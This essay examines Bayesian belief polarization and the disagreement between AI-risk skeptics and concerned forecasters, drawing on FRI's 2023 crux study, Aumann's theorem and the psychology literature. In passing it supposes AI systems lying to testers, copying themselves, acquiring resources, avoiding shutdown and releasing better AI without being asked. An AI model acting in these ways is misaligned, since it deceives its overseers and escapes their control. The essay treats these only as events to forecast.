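Superforecasters have the advantage of practice in revising their estimates, and Tetlock's research found that the best forecasters had broad interests and open minds, as Penn Today's *Chances are, you're not as open-minded as you think* notes. But they can't find out whether they have revised their estimates of extinction by 2100 too little, as they could on short-run questions. Even Tetlock's foxes, who were better than other experts at changing their minds, revised their estimates only a little over half as much as they should have.

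Trained forecasters therefore seem more likely to update in parallel than to polarize, though no one has run the death penalty experiment on superforecasters. The effect of arguing with each other directly is less clear. Guess and Coppock speculate that evidence might drive people apart in disputes where the two sides routinely insult each other. FRI's discussions were moderated, so we can infer little from them about angrier public arguments over AI.

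## Can rational people read the same evidence in opposite ways?

Two people who follow Bayes' rule can end up with beliefs further apart while agreeing about the evidence, and under some conditions they should even change their beliefs in opposite directions. Psychologists have often treated this belief polarization as plainly irrational. Lee Ross, one of the researchers behind the Stanford death penalty experiment, overstated the case when he wrote with a colleague in 1982 that it conflicted with every sensible way of learning from evidence they could imagine.

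### When shared evidence widens the gap

In FRI's 2023 study, the median skeptic initially put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, and the median concerned forecaster put it at 25%. Suppose two forecasters with those estimates see some evidence and agree that it is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The skeptic's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%, and the concerned forecaster's odds rise from 1:3 to 10:3, or about 77%. The gap between their probabilities triples from 25 percentage points to 76, but the gap in log odds stays the same because the concerned forecaster's odds are still 333 times the skeptic's.

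The gap in percentage points depends on how strong the evidence is:

| Likelihood ratio | Skeptic | Concerned forecaster | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.01% | 3.2% | 3.2 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| 10 | 1% | 77% | 76 |
| 55 | 5% | 95% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.7% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 99.97% | 9 |

Alarming evidence widens the gap between these two forecasts until the likelihood ratio reaches about 55, and they aren't close together until the ratio is in the thousands. Reassuring evidence brings them together much sooner because it moves both toward zero.

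A growing gap is therefore weak evidence of bias. The political scientist John Bullock went further in 2009, arguing that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias, because Bayesians can learn and still disagree. This is true if we know only that they disagree, but there are other ways to detect bias.

### How one test can reassure one person and alarm another

In the example above, both forecasters became more worried. For them to move in opposite directions, the same evidence must have a likelihood ratio above 1 for one and below 1 for the other. This can happen if they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means.

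Suppose researchers test a new AI system and find that it has a dangerous ability. Nadia puts the chance that AI will prove catastrophic at 5%, which is between the two camps, and Omar puts it at 25%. Nadia is 90% sure that developers fix the dangers that tests reveal, while Omar thinks there is only a 10% chance that they do.

They agree on how likely the test is to find a dangerous ability in each of four possible situations (the numbers are invented):

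| | Developers fix dangers found in tests | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| AI will prove catastrophic | 20% | 60% |
| AI won't prove catastrophic | 40% | 20% |

If developers fix the dangers that tests find, a catastrophe would probably come from a danger the tests missed. Finding a danger is then a good sign, twice as likely in a world that turns out fine as in one headed for catastrophe. If developers don't fix the dangers, finding one mostly shows that AI systems are dangerous, and is three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe.

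Nadia has to average over both possibilities. If AI will be catastrophic, she thinks the chance of this test result is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24. If it won't, the chance is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.38. Her likelihood ratio is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63, and her forecast falls from 5% to about 3.2%.

Omar's figures are 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56 and 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.22, so his likelihood ratio is about 2.5 and his forecast rises from 25% to about 46%.

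Neither forecaster has made a mistake or ignored anything. With these numbers, the result should reassure anyone who is more than two-thirds sure that developers fix the dangers and alarm anyone who is less sure.

The example treats the two questions as independent, so learning whether developers fix dangers wouldn't by itself change anyone's forecast of catastrophe. Real forecasters would probably think the two are connected, but they can diverge even if the two are independent.

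### Distrust of the source

Stults (2009), in *converging and diverging views*, quotes a passage from *Probability Theory*, a 2003 book by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes imagines a Mr. A, who is nearly certain of some claim, and a Mr. B, who doubts it. Evidence for the claim can't make Mr. A much more certain but should move Mr. B toward him, while evidence against it should move Mr. A toward Mr. B. Jaynes warns that new information doesn't always bring the two closer, however we measure the gap, even though these cases seem to suggest it will.

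One reason is that people usually hear about facts from someone else, and what they conclude depends on how much they trust that person. Jaynes thought scientists reach agreement quickly because they trust each other's experiments, whereas people distrust nearly everyone who wants to talk about politics. He argued that a researcher's report of extrasensory perception can even make listeners believe in it less, if they already think deception is more likely than a real effect.

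A commenter on Stults's post objected that even a dishonest opponent is slightly more likely to make a claim if it is true, so hearing it should never reduce anyone's belief. The commenter is right that distrust normally only moves the likelihood ratio toward 1. A claim should lower belief only if people make it more often when it is false than when it is true, which does sometimes happen. When a bank's managers announce that everyone's money is safe, depositors have reason to worry, because the managers of a sound bank rarely need to say so.

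Distrust alone would therefore make forecasters differ in how strongly they respond to the same warning. For example, when a company calls its own AI system dangerous, someone who trusts the company might become much more worried, while a skeptic who thinks AI companies exaggerate how powerful their products are might barely react.

### Which beliefs allow polarization?

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when two Bayesians can update in opposite directions on the same evidence. They assumed that the two people agree, as Nadia and Omar do, on which facts affect which others and how strongly, and that they differ only in their starting beliefs.

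If the evidence depends only on the claim in dispute, two people have the same likelihood ratio and must update their beliefs in the same direction. If it also depends on something else they disagree about, they can update in opposite directions. Jern and colleagues illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the better player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is better.

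When evidence depends only on the disputed claim, Bayesian opponents who see the same evidence can't move toward each other or apart. Any pattern of connections that allows them to move toward each other in some cases also allows them to move apart in others, although people usually consider only the first reasonable. In 30 of the 121 pairs of opponents in FRI's 2023 study, the two forecasters moved toward each other. If they were responding rationally to the same information, they must also have had different background beliefs.

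An experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous closely resembles the example of Nadia and Omar. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a technological breakdown that ended without a disaster. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) combines the results of two such studies. Among supporters, 54% became more favorable to nuclear power and 7% less favorable. Among opponents, 45% became more opposed and 7% less opposed. Participants reported these changes themselves, which was also a weakness of the Stanford experiment.

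Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have thought breakdowns were inevitable and that a safe plant was one that could contain them, while opponents may have thought a safe plant wouldn't break down. If so, both groups were right to become more confident.

Jern and colleagues explain the Stanford results in a similar way. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty thinks that most experts disagree with her and that experts who are wrong produce unreliable studies. She should then expect mixed findings if she is right about deterrence, and findings that mostly agree with the experts if they are right. Mixed evidence therefore supports her view. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, it raises her belief in deterrence from 80% to about 88% and lowers the belief of an opponent with the reverse assumptions from 20% to about 12%.

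Nobody knows whether the participants in either experiment had these assumptions. Jern and colleagues claim only that the results don't rule them out.

To see how often rational polarization might occur, the researchers simulated pairs of Bayesians with randomly chosen probabilities, looking only at situations in which the pair's beliefs could move apart. They did move apart in about 5% to 12% of trials. Real situations aren't random, but this suggests that rational polarization isn't the usual outcome, though it doesn't require a very special set of probabilities.

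They also ran an experiment with 417 people, based on a puzzle about two doctors. A patient has one of four diseases, two in class L and two in class Y. One doctor thinks there is a 65% chance that the disease is in class Y, mostly because one disease in that class is common. She then sees two test results, one pointing to the common Y disease, which she had given a 40% chance, and the other to a rare L disease, which she had given 5%. At least one result must be wrong, and it is probably the one pointing to the rare disease. If the test identifies the right disease 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time, her belief in class Y should rise to 82%. A doctor with the opposite expectations should become equally confident in class L from the same results.

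The researchers gave one group of participants results that should have made them more certain, gave a second group results that should have made them less certain, and gave a control group results that shouldn't have changed their minds. They also reminded some people in each group that the two tests couldn't both be accurate. Among those who got the reminder, 43% of the people who should have become more certain did, compared with 22% of the control group. Of those who should have become less certain, 63% did, compared with 39% of the control group.

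People tended to respond in the right direction, but many didn't. Without the reminder, the most common response among people who should have become more certain was to become less certain. None of them had a stake in the answer, so the experiment can't show how they would reason about something they cared about.

### Would unlimited evidence bring agreement?

It might seem that Nadia and Omar just need more tests. Suppose researchers run thousands of independent tests, and the chance of finding a dangerous ability in each is the same as before. The share of tests that find something will reveal which box of the table they are in, with one exception:

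| Share of tests that find a dangerous ability | Nadia's forecast | Omar's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 32% | 3.6% |

A share of 20% could mean either that AI will prove catastrophic and developers fix the dangers they find, or that AI won't prove catastrophic and developers leave those dangers unfixed. More tests can't show which explanation is right, so Nadia and Omar have to rely on their prior beliefs. Nadia trusts developers to fix what they find, so she worries that the tests are missing the real dangers. Omar never trusted developers, so he concludes that there isn't much danger to find. They have therefore swapped sides, and more tests won't change that.

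In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016), the economists Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz proved that a substantial disagreement can last forever, even with endless evidence, if people are even slightly unsure how to interpret it. Earlier theorems had shown that people who see endless evidence will eventually agree, as long as they know how likely each observation is under each hypothesis. The economists also worked out conditions under which slight uncertainty about interpretation leads to only slight disagreement.

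A long record of AI tests and incidents might therefore not settle the argument if the camps disagree about what such a record should look like. They might settle it with other kinds of evidence. In the example, Nadia and Omar could find out whether developers fixed the dangers.

### The agreement theorem

A theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) seems to suggest that rational people cannot read the same evidence in opposite ways. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows *that*, and so on.

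In Aumann's main illustration, two people have a coin that may be biased, and both start out thinking every possible bias is equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. Ana gets heads and estimates a 2/3 chance that the next toss will be heads. Ben gets tails and estimates 1/3. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both change their estimates to 1/2.

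Agreement might take longer if each person had made several tosses. Ana would also say 2/3 after three heads and a tail, and Ben would also say 1/3 after one head and three tails, so neither could tell from the other's estimate how many tosses the other had made. But the theorem implies that they will eventually give the same number if they keep announcing their revised estimates.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson take the theorem to mean that merely knowing someone's opinion gives you a powerful summary of everything that person knows, though they add that the theorem needs many strong assumptions (quoted in Econlib's *Cowen and Hanson's "Are Disagreements Honest?" summarizes the theoretical case*, 2015).

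Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as another of Aumann's examples shows. A hidden four-sided die has landed on 1. Ana learns only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is a 4. Both then estimate the chance that it is either 1 or 4. Ana thinks it is 1/2 and Ben thinks it is 1/3. Each can work out the other's answer, but the disagreement remains because Ben can't be sure that Ana knows his answer.

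Saying the answers aloud solves this. If the number were 3, Ana would learn from Ben's answer that it isn't 4, and she would change her answer to zero. When she sticks with 1/2, Ben realizes the number must be 1 or 2 and changes his answer to 1/2 as well.

FRI's forecasters could discuss their forecasts with each other, so a lack of common knowledge probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement. A common prior is a much less realistic assumption. The economist John Harsanyi defended it by arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. If he was right, the forecasters' different starting points must reflect different information they had picked up over their lives, and exchanging opinions should still have made their forecasts converge.

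Aumann thought his theorem might count against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other do disagree about probabilities. But he didn't consider this conclusive, because they might suspect each other of systematic bias. He also noted that it makes sense to reconcile experts' probabilities if they differ because the experts have different information, but not if their priors are innately different.

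Economists usually justify assuming that people have similar priors by arguing that enough shared experience will remove disagreements. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, an earlier paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, questions this argument because people may interpret the shared experience differently.

Suspicion of bias also matters for the AI camps. A skeptic who thinks the concerned camp trusts theory too much can attribute its 25% forecast to this habit and learn little from it. In 2023, one skeptic doubled a very low forecast because most other people's were higher, which is the sort of change the theorem implies people should make. But it would take about eight doublings to get from the skeptics' initial median of 0.1% to the concerned camp's 25%.

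### Is it fair to look harder at hostile evidence?

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) that people who look harder for flaws in evidence against their views, as the Stanford students did, can still end up with reasonable beliefs.

Kelly compares this habit with what he calls Kripkean dogmatism, after the philosopher Saul Kripke. A dogmatist reasons that if his belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, so he can ignore it. Kelly thinks this is clearly unreasonable. If two equally reliable experts disagree, the dogmatist will believe whichever he hears first.

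Someone who looks hard at evidence against their view may find a real problem with it. Kelly imagines that Cebes, a character in one of Plato's dialogues, doubts that people have immortal souls. When Socrates argues that they do, Cebes studies the argument with unusual care and notices that it uses a word in two different senses. The flaw is real, even though he wouldn't have noticed it if he had liked the conclusion.

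Looking harder can also turn up other explanations. Suppose an AI system lies to a tester. A forecaster might think this is 50% likely if AI systems tend to develop dangerous goals and 5% likely if they don't, a likelihood ratio of 10. A skeptic then reads the system's instructions more closely and sees a hint that lying is acceptable. If this raises the second figure to 30% and leaves the first unchanged, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.7. The skeptic now understands the evidence better, even if they read it closely because they disliked the result.

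Kelly points out that scientists also spend more time on results that don't fit their theories than on results that do. He considers the objection that this habit, like dogmatism, makes a person's conclusions depend on the order in which they see the evidence. He answers that people who see the same data in a different order may think of different explanations, and that these explanations are part of their evidence in a broad sense.

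But Kelly concedes that people who scrutinize one side more closely end up with a biased sample of the flaws and explanations they could have found. Anyone who knows this, which would include most trained forecasters, should be less confident in the beliefs that benefited from the uneven scrutiny.

*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) notes that Kelly reaches his view by contrasting selective scrutiny with dogmatism. A selective reader easily looks better than a dogmatist, but looks much worse next to someone who examines both sides equally carefully.

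 That is an easy comparison to win. Next to someone who examines both sides equally carefully, the selective reader looks much worse.

Arguing with opponents should reduce selective scrutiny, because each side raises objections the other didn't look for. If selective scrutiny were the main reason the AI camps disagree, eight weeks of exchanging objections in 2023 should have closed a good part of the gap between them. The gap hardly changed, so different priors and background beliefs probably matter more.

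### Counting evidence twice

Jervis criticized the analysts of Iraq's weapons for counting their own beliefs as new evidence. Rabin and Schrag describe a teacher who makes the same mistake. He reasonably gives a good student the benefit of the doubt on an unclear exam answer, but then treats her grade as further evidence of her ability.

Rabin and Schrag modeled how much harm this kind of error can do. In their model, a person starts out thinking two hypotheses are equally likely, then receives a long series of independent signals. Each signal has the same chance, say 60%, of pointing to the true hypothesis. When a signal conflicts with the hypothesis the person currently favors, they sometimes misread it as support. They don't realize this, and otherwise they follow Bayes' rule.

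Suppose this person misreads a quarter of the conflicting signals and has come to favor the false hypothesis. About 40% of the signals support it, and the person misreads a quarter of the other 60%, so 55% seem to support it. The person therefore tends to become more confident in the false hypothesis as evidence comes in. With these numbers, the person has a 17.5% chance of ending up almost certain of the wrong answer forever. If the person misread fewer than one in six conflicting signals, they would always discover the truth eventually.

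People in the model are usually overconfident. But someone who has only recently changed their mind is probably not confident enough in their new view, because until then they were misreading evidence that supported it.

Jern and colleagues reply that it isn't always wrong to discount evidence because of a belief and then hold that belief more strongly. The doctor in their puzzle does this when she decides that the result for the rare disease is probably a mistake. But she has to allow for the possibility that it is correct, so her belief in class Y rises only to 82%. If she ignored that result and took the other at face value, she would be about 90% sure, which is more than the evidence justifies.

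### How to tell bias from different assumptions

A belief that grows stronger whatever happens is one sign of bias, because no set of background beliefs can make that pattern rational. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes more convinced that a roulette wheel favors red after every spin, whether the ball lands on red, black or green.

The same check works for Nadia and Omar. These are the forecasts they should make after each possible result of a single test:

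| | Before the test | It finds a dangerous ability | It finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 5% | 3.2% | 6.1% |
| Omar | 25% | 46% | 16% |

A dangerous finding can rationally reassure Nadia only if a clean result would make her slightly more worried, as it might if she fears that the testers would have missed something. If both results would reassure her, she is biased. The same is true of Omar if both would make him more worried. Researchers could check for this bias by asking them before the test what they would forecast after each result.

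In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst uses the same principle to criticize most rational explanations of polarization. Dorst points out that people who follow the standard Bayesian account can't predict which way their own opinions will move, but real people often can, for example when they join a group that mostly shares one view. Background beliefs like Nadia's and Omar's can't explain these predictable changes. Dorst concludes that the standard account is wrong, rather than that the changes are irrational.

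Predictable changes are at least a reason for a forecaster to look again, as one skeptic did in 2023.

Another approach is to settle the background question and see whether the two forecasters still diverge. If Nadia and Omar see the dangerous finding and then learn that developers do fix such dangers, both forecasts should end up lower than they started, at 2.6% and 14%. If they learn that developers don't, both should end up higher, at 14% and 50%. If Nadia still feels reassured after learning that developers don't fix such dangers, her trust in developers wasn't the real reason the finding reassured her.

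Researchers can also estimate which background beliefs matter. *Rational Irrationality*, a study of opinions about climate change, fits models like those of Jern and colleagues to experimental data to identify what contributes to polarization. But someone can nearly always think of a background belief that would excuse a response after the fact, so this kind of explanation is more convincing if participants state their background beliefs before they see the evidence.

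Experimenters can avoid some of this difficulty by assigning people's initial beliefs at random. In a 1983 study by Darley and Gross, which Rabin and Schrag describe, students estimated a nine-year-old girl's reading level. Some had learned that her parents were college graduates with white-collar jobs, and others that her parents had only finished high school and had blue-collar jobs. The first group's average estimate was a grade level of 4.29, and the second group's was 3.90. Other students learned one of the same two backgrounds and also watched a video of the girl answering questions, with mixed success. They all saw the same video, but their averages were further apart, at 4.67 and 3.71.

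Rabin and Schrag think this is better evidence of bias than the Stanford experiment. People who already support or oppose the death penalty may always have interpreted evidence differently, but these students came to their beliefs about the girl by chance. The test isn't perfect, because the students could also have used what they knew about her background to interpret her answers.

Outside the laboratory, researchers need an independent measure of how surprising an event was. In *Identifying Confirmatory Bias in the Field*, Andrews, Logan and Sinkey looked for bias among the experts who rank American college football teams every week. They compared game results with market expectations to get a standard for judging how the experts responded.

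Unlike football experts, who get new results every week, people forecasting a catastrophe by 2100 have to rely on nearer-term events that bear on the question indirectly. In 2023, FRI asked concerned and skeptical forecasters to state in advance how some of these events would change their forecasts.

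## Which events would narrow the gap, and which would widen it?

In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues mainly looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. If the camps disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things from the next few years, they could wait and see who was right. But resolving even the best question the researchers found would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned forecaster, and resolving several others would increase it.

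### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Every two weeks, FRI's staff picked about 11 of the most promising cruxes from the 250 or so suggested, turned them into forecasting questions and asked everyone to spend around ten minutes on each. This produced 33 quick questions.

Participants also spent about an hour each on four in-depth questions. Three were more careful versions of quick questions and covered the period to 2030: whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size, and whether the US government would adopt a set of AI policies. The fourth was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070.

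For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it was. The researchers then calculated what each person should forecast if the answer was no, using the fact that the figures have to fit together:

forecast now = (chance of yes × forecast if yes) + (chance of no × forecast if no)

Rosenberg and colleagues judge a crux by how much people can *expect* to learn from it, which depends on both how likely it is and how much it would change their minds. People often call an event a crux if it would change their minds a lot, however unlikely it is, but Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" or "green flags". For example, AI causing the two escalating disasters is a red flag but a poor crux for the median skeptic, who would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if it happened but gave it only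 a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030.

### How much would one person learn?

The study's first measure, the value of information (VOI), is how much a person expects the answer to a question to improve their own forecast. It is based on the logarithmic scoring rule, in which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 20% chance scores log 0.2, or −0.70, and someone who gave it 28% scores −0.55, which is better because it is closer to zero.

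Suppose an answer moves someone's forecast from *p* to *q*. If *q* is the right probability, the average improvement in their score is:

D = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. VOI is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her forecast would be 28% if this happened and 15.7% if it didn't. With base-10 logarithms, D is 0.00797 for a yes and 0.00266 for a no, so:

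VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 = 0.0045

This number is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers compare it with the value of learning whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which is the most a person could learn. For Alice, that would be worth 0.217, so her crux is worth 2.08% of the maximum, similar to the best questions for the concerned camp.

### Would two people end up closer?

Two people can learn a lot from the answer to a question and still disagree as much as before. The second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), is how much the answer should reduce their disagreement. A crux is convergent if its VOD is positive and divergent if its VOD is negative.

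The researchers measure disagreement by adding up how much each person's score would improve if they adopted the other's forecast and the other were right. This sum equals the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log odds, so it combines the two measures of the camps' distance that gave such different results for the study as a whole.

VOD is the present disagreement minus the expected disagreement once the answer is known. The two people usually disagree about how likely a yes is, so the researchers compromise by converting both estimates to odds, multiplying them and taking the square root.

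In an ideal case, two forecasters would disagree only about whether an event will happen. Suppose one gives artificial general intelligence a 99% chance of arriving and puts the risk of catastrophe at 60%. The other gives it a 1% chance and puts the risk at 1%, but agrees that the risk would be 60% if it did arrive. Their disagreement is about 1.28 now. It would vanish if the technology arrived and grow to about 1.5 if it didn't. If they use a compromise probability of 50% for its arrival, they can expect to lose about 40% of their disagreement.

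None of the real questions came close to this for a typical pair. The table shows ten of them, and its last column gives the median change in disagreement across all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. A minus sign means the pair would end up closer.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Risk if yes: concerned | Risk if yes: skeptics | Expected change in disagreement |
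|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% | −5.4% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% | −2.1% |
| AI writes and releases better AI without being asked | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% | −1.6% |
| Superforecasters' median for AI risk reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% | −0.6% |
| Governments enforce a six-month pause in AI research | 5% | 3% | 9% | 0.09% | +1.5% |
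| AI solves one of a list of famous math problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% | +1.6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI safe | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | +2.0% |
| World output grows by over 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% | 26% | 0.5% | +5.3% |
| The US adopts at least four of twelve AI policy proposals | 65% | 15% | 20% | 0.1% | +7.1% |
| Leading safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% | +10.3% |

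(The first row and the row on growth come from in-depth questions and the rest from quick ones. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may come from different people.)

### The best convergent crux

The question in the first row was whether ARC Evals or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI could plan how to copy itself, acquire resources effectively, and avoid being deactivated when operating "in the wild". ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. This question, counting its quick version, was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The next-best question came first for only seven.

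Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with Blake, the skeptic who had argued with Wesley, and a concerned participant they call Yael. This pair had the median result.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the three abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

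With a compromise 22.17% chance of a yes, the expected gap is 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is one point less than the present gap.

The researchers instead report that the gap would fall to 21.48 points. This figure comes from their own measure of disagreement, which falls by 5.35% for this pair. Reducing the 22.7-point gap by 5.35% gives roughly 21.48 points, but that isn't the average gap Blake and Yael should expect.

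Blake and Yael would both become more worried if the answer were yes and less worried if it were no. A yes would widen the gap between them because Yael's worry would increase much more than Blake's, while a no would narrow it. The question counts as convergent because a no is more likely.

The expected convergence also depends on the compromise probability of a yes, which is lower than Yael's. By her own estimate, her forecast should stay at 22.9% on average, because the possible rise to 30.5% and the possible fall to 19.4% balance when weighted by their probabilities. Under the compromise, her average forecast falls to about 21.9%, while Blake's hardly changes. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points if Yael is right about the chance of a yes, and falls to 20.9 if Blake is right. The expected convergence therefore rests mostly on the assumption that Yael has overestimated how soon evaluators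 will find something alarming.

The effect is bigger for pairs who disagree more about what evaluators will find. Flint, a skeptic, gave the finding a 1% chance, and Riley, a concerned participant, gave it 55%, with 10% as the compromise between them. A negative answer would lower Riley's forecast from 30% to about 24%, and the question should remove 23% of this pair's disagreement.

Blake is also unusually unresponsive for a skeptic on this question. The median skeptic would raise their forecast tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if the answer were yes. That fits the skeptics' complaint that the case for AI risk was too theoretical. But 1% would still be far below the concerned camp's forecast.

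### Does a yes mean more danger or less?

Rosenberg and colleagues write that nearly all the participants would become more worried if evaluators found the three abilities, but the reasons they report from the concerned camp are more mixed. One participant would add ten percentage points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Two others would become less worried, one because the finding would mean that evaluators were doing their job well enough to reveal the behavior by 2030. Another expected the finding to bring both a better policy response and an earlier arrival of dangerous AI, and didn't know how these would balance out.

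James was the only skeptic who doubted that the finding would point to much danger. He noted that an AI might have all three abilities in a very weak form, that having an ability doesn't mean using it, and that the finding would probably make people work harder on safety.

Alex Lawsen, who commented on the study, pointed out a problem related to James's first point. When forecasters are asked how they would react if a question resolved yes, those who expect AI to be dangerous may imagine a more alarming event than those who don't. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a concerned forecaster might picture it holding out against a powerful government, while a skeptic might picture something harmless that only technically counts. They would then give very different answers even if they would react the same way to any particular event.

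The evaluators' question is worded broadly enough that quite different events could lead to a yes. An AI might avoid deactivation by renting servers from several companies, so that new copies start up whenever someone turns one off, or by breaking into secure computing centers, which is much harder. The evaluators also set their own standard for what counts as effective. Forecasters who seem to disagree about what a yes would mean may therefore partly be expecting different kinds of yes.

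Forecasters were even more divided about economic growth. These are the numbers who thought that growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would mean a higher or lower risk of catastrophe by 2100:

| | Higher risk | Lower risk | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Skeptics | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Those who expected higher risk mostly saw such growth as a sign of very powerful AI. One skeptic added that the whole world would probably be using the same technology, which could leave society more exposed if it went wrong. Those who expected lower risk thought the growth would show that people could control powerful AI well enough to profit from it. One concerned participant reasoned that if humanity had survived such a year, it had probably already survived the arrival of AI smarter than people.

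The question about growth was the most informative one for the concerned camp, with a median value of 8.9% of the maximum. But people who agree that an event matters can still disagree about whether it is good news. Economists and AI researchers often argue about whether AI will cause explosive growth, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest they should spend more of that time on what the growth would mean for risk.

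The answers also don't show what participants thought the events would *cause*. Most seem to have considered everything they could infer from a yes. For example, someone might think that strict AI laws reduce risk and still become more worried on hearing that Congress had passed them, because something frightening had probably happened first.

### Whose change of mind would matter?

Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned camp, this was whether at least three of five AI safety researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk at 5% or more.

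| Question | Value to the concerned camp | Value to the skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers halve their estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
| Superforecasters' median reaches 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |

(The figures are median VOI as a share of the maximum.)

The concerned camp would adjust its forecasts if superforecasters changed their minds, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about safety researchers wouldn't adjust theirs at all if those researchers did. Gus, the skeptic who distrusted thought experiments, said that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". He wasn't sure why he should follow them later if they couldn't convince him now, though it would depend on their reasons.

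The most divergent crux in the study was whether safety researchers would halve their risk estimates. The median pair on this question was Riley and a skeptic called Claire, who put the risk at 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of halving their estimates, and Claire gave them 1%. Riley's forecast would fall from 30% to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't, while Claire's would stay the same either way.

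The gap between them is therefore equal to Riley's forecast, to within a tiny fraction of a point. The compromise chance of a yes is about 4.8%, so the expected gap is 0.048 × 15 + 0.952 × 33.8, or about 32.9 points, compared with 30 now. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 33.1, which again comes from their own measure of disagreement.)

As with Blake and Yael, the result depends on the compromise. If Riley's 20% is right, the average gap stays at 30 points. Riley expects some good news that Claire thinks is very unlikely. If Claire is right about that, Riley will be disappointed and become more worried.

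The skeptics' top question is also less useful than it looks. It was about whether superforecasters would change their minds, and nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, so it is partly about whether the skeptics themselves will change their minds and doesn't identify what would convince them. The question on lethal technology, which ranked second for skeptics by raw VOI, has a similar problem. It was about whether a panel of top superforecasters would think it at least 90% likely that a technology able to cause human extinction would exist by 2100.

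### Why skeptics can't expect to move far

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect a large increase, because their current forecast should already equal the average of their possible future forecasts, weighted by likelihood. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that events by 2030 will raise their forecast to 1%. Even if the forecast fell to zero in every other case, the average would be 0.2%, so their current forecast should be at least 0.2%.

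A skeptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to reaching 1%, and at most a 0.4% chance to reaching 25%.

A concerned forecaster at 25% has much more room to move. They could coherently think there is a 75% chance that their forecast will fall to 5%, as long as they expect it to rise to 85% otherwise. This is one reason most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned camp becoming less worried.

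Skeptics also have less to learn, because they are already nearly sure of the answer. Finding out for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe has a value of information (VOI) of 0.24 for someone who puts the probability at 25%, but 0.0034 for someone who puts it at 0.1%. It therefore helps to compare each person's VOI with their own maximum.

But this arithmetic limits only what skeptics can expect, and events could still surprise them. When the researchers recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned camp's estimates of how likely each event was, the median for the evaluators' question rose about 120-fold. If the concerned camp is right about what evaluators will find, the skeptics will change their minds much more than they expect to.

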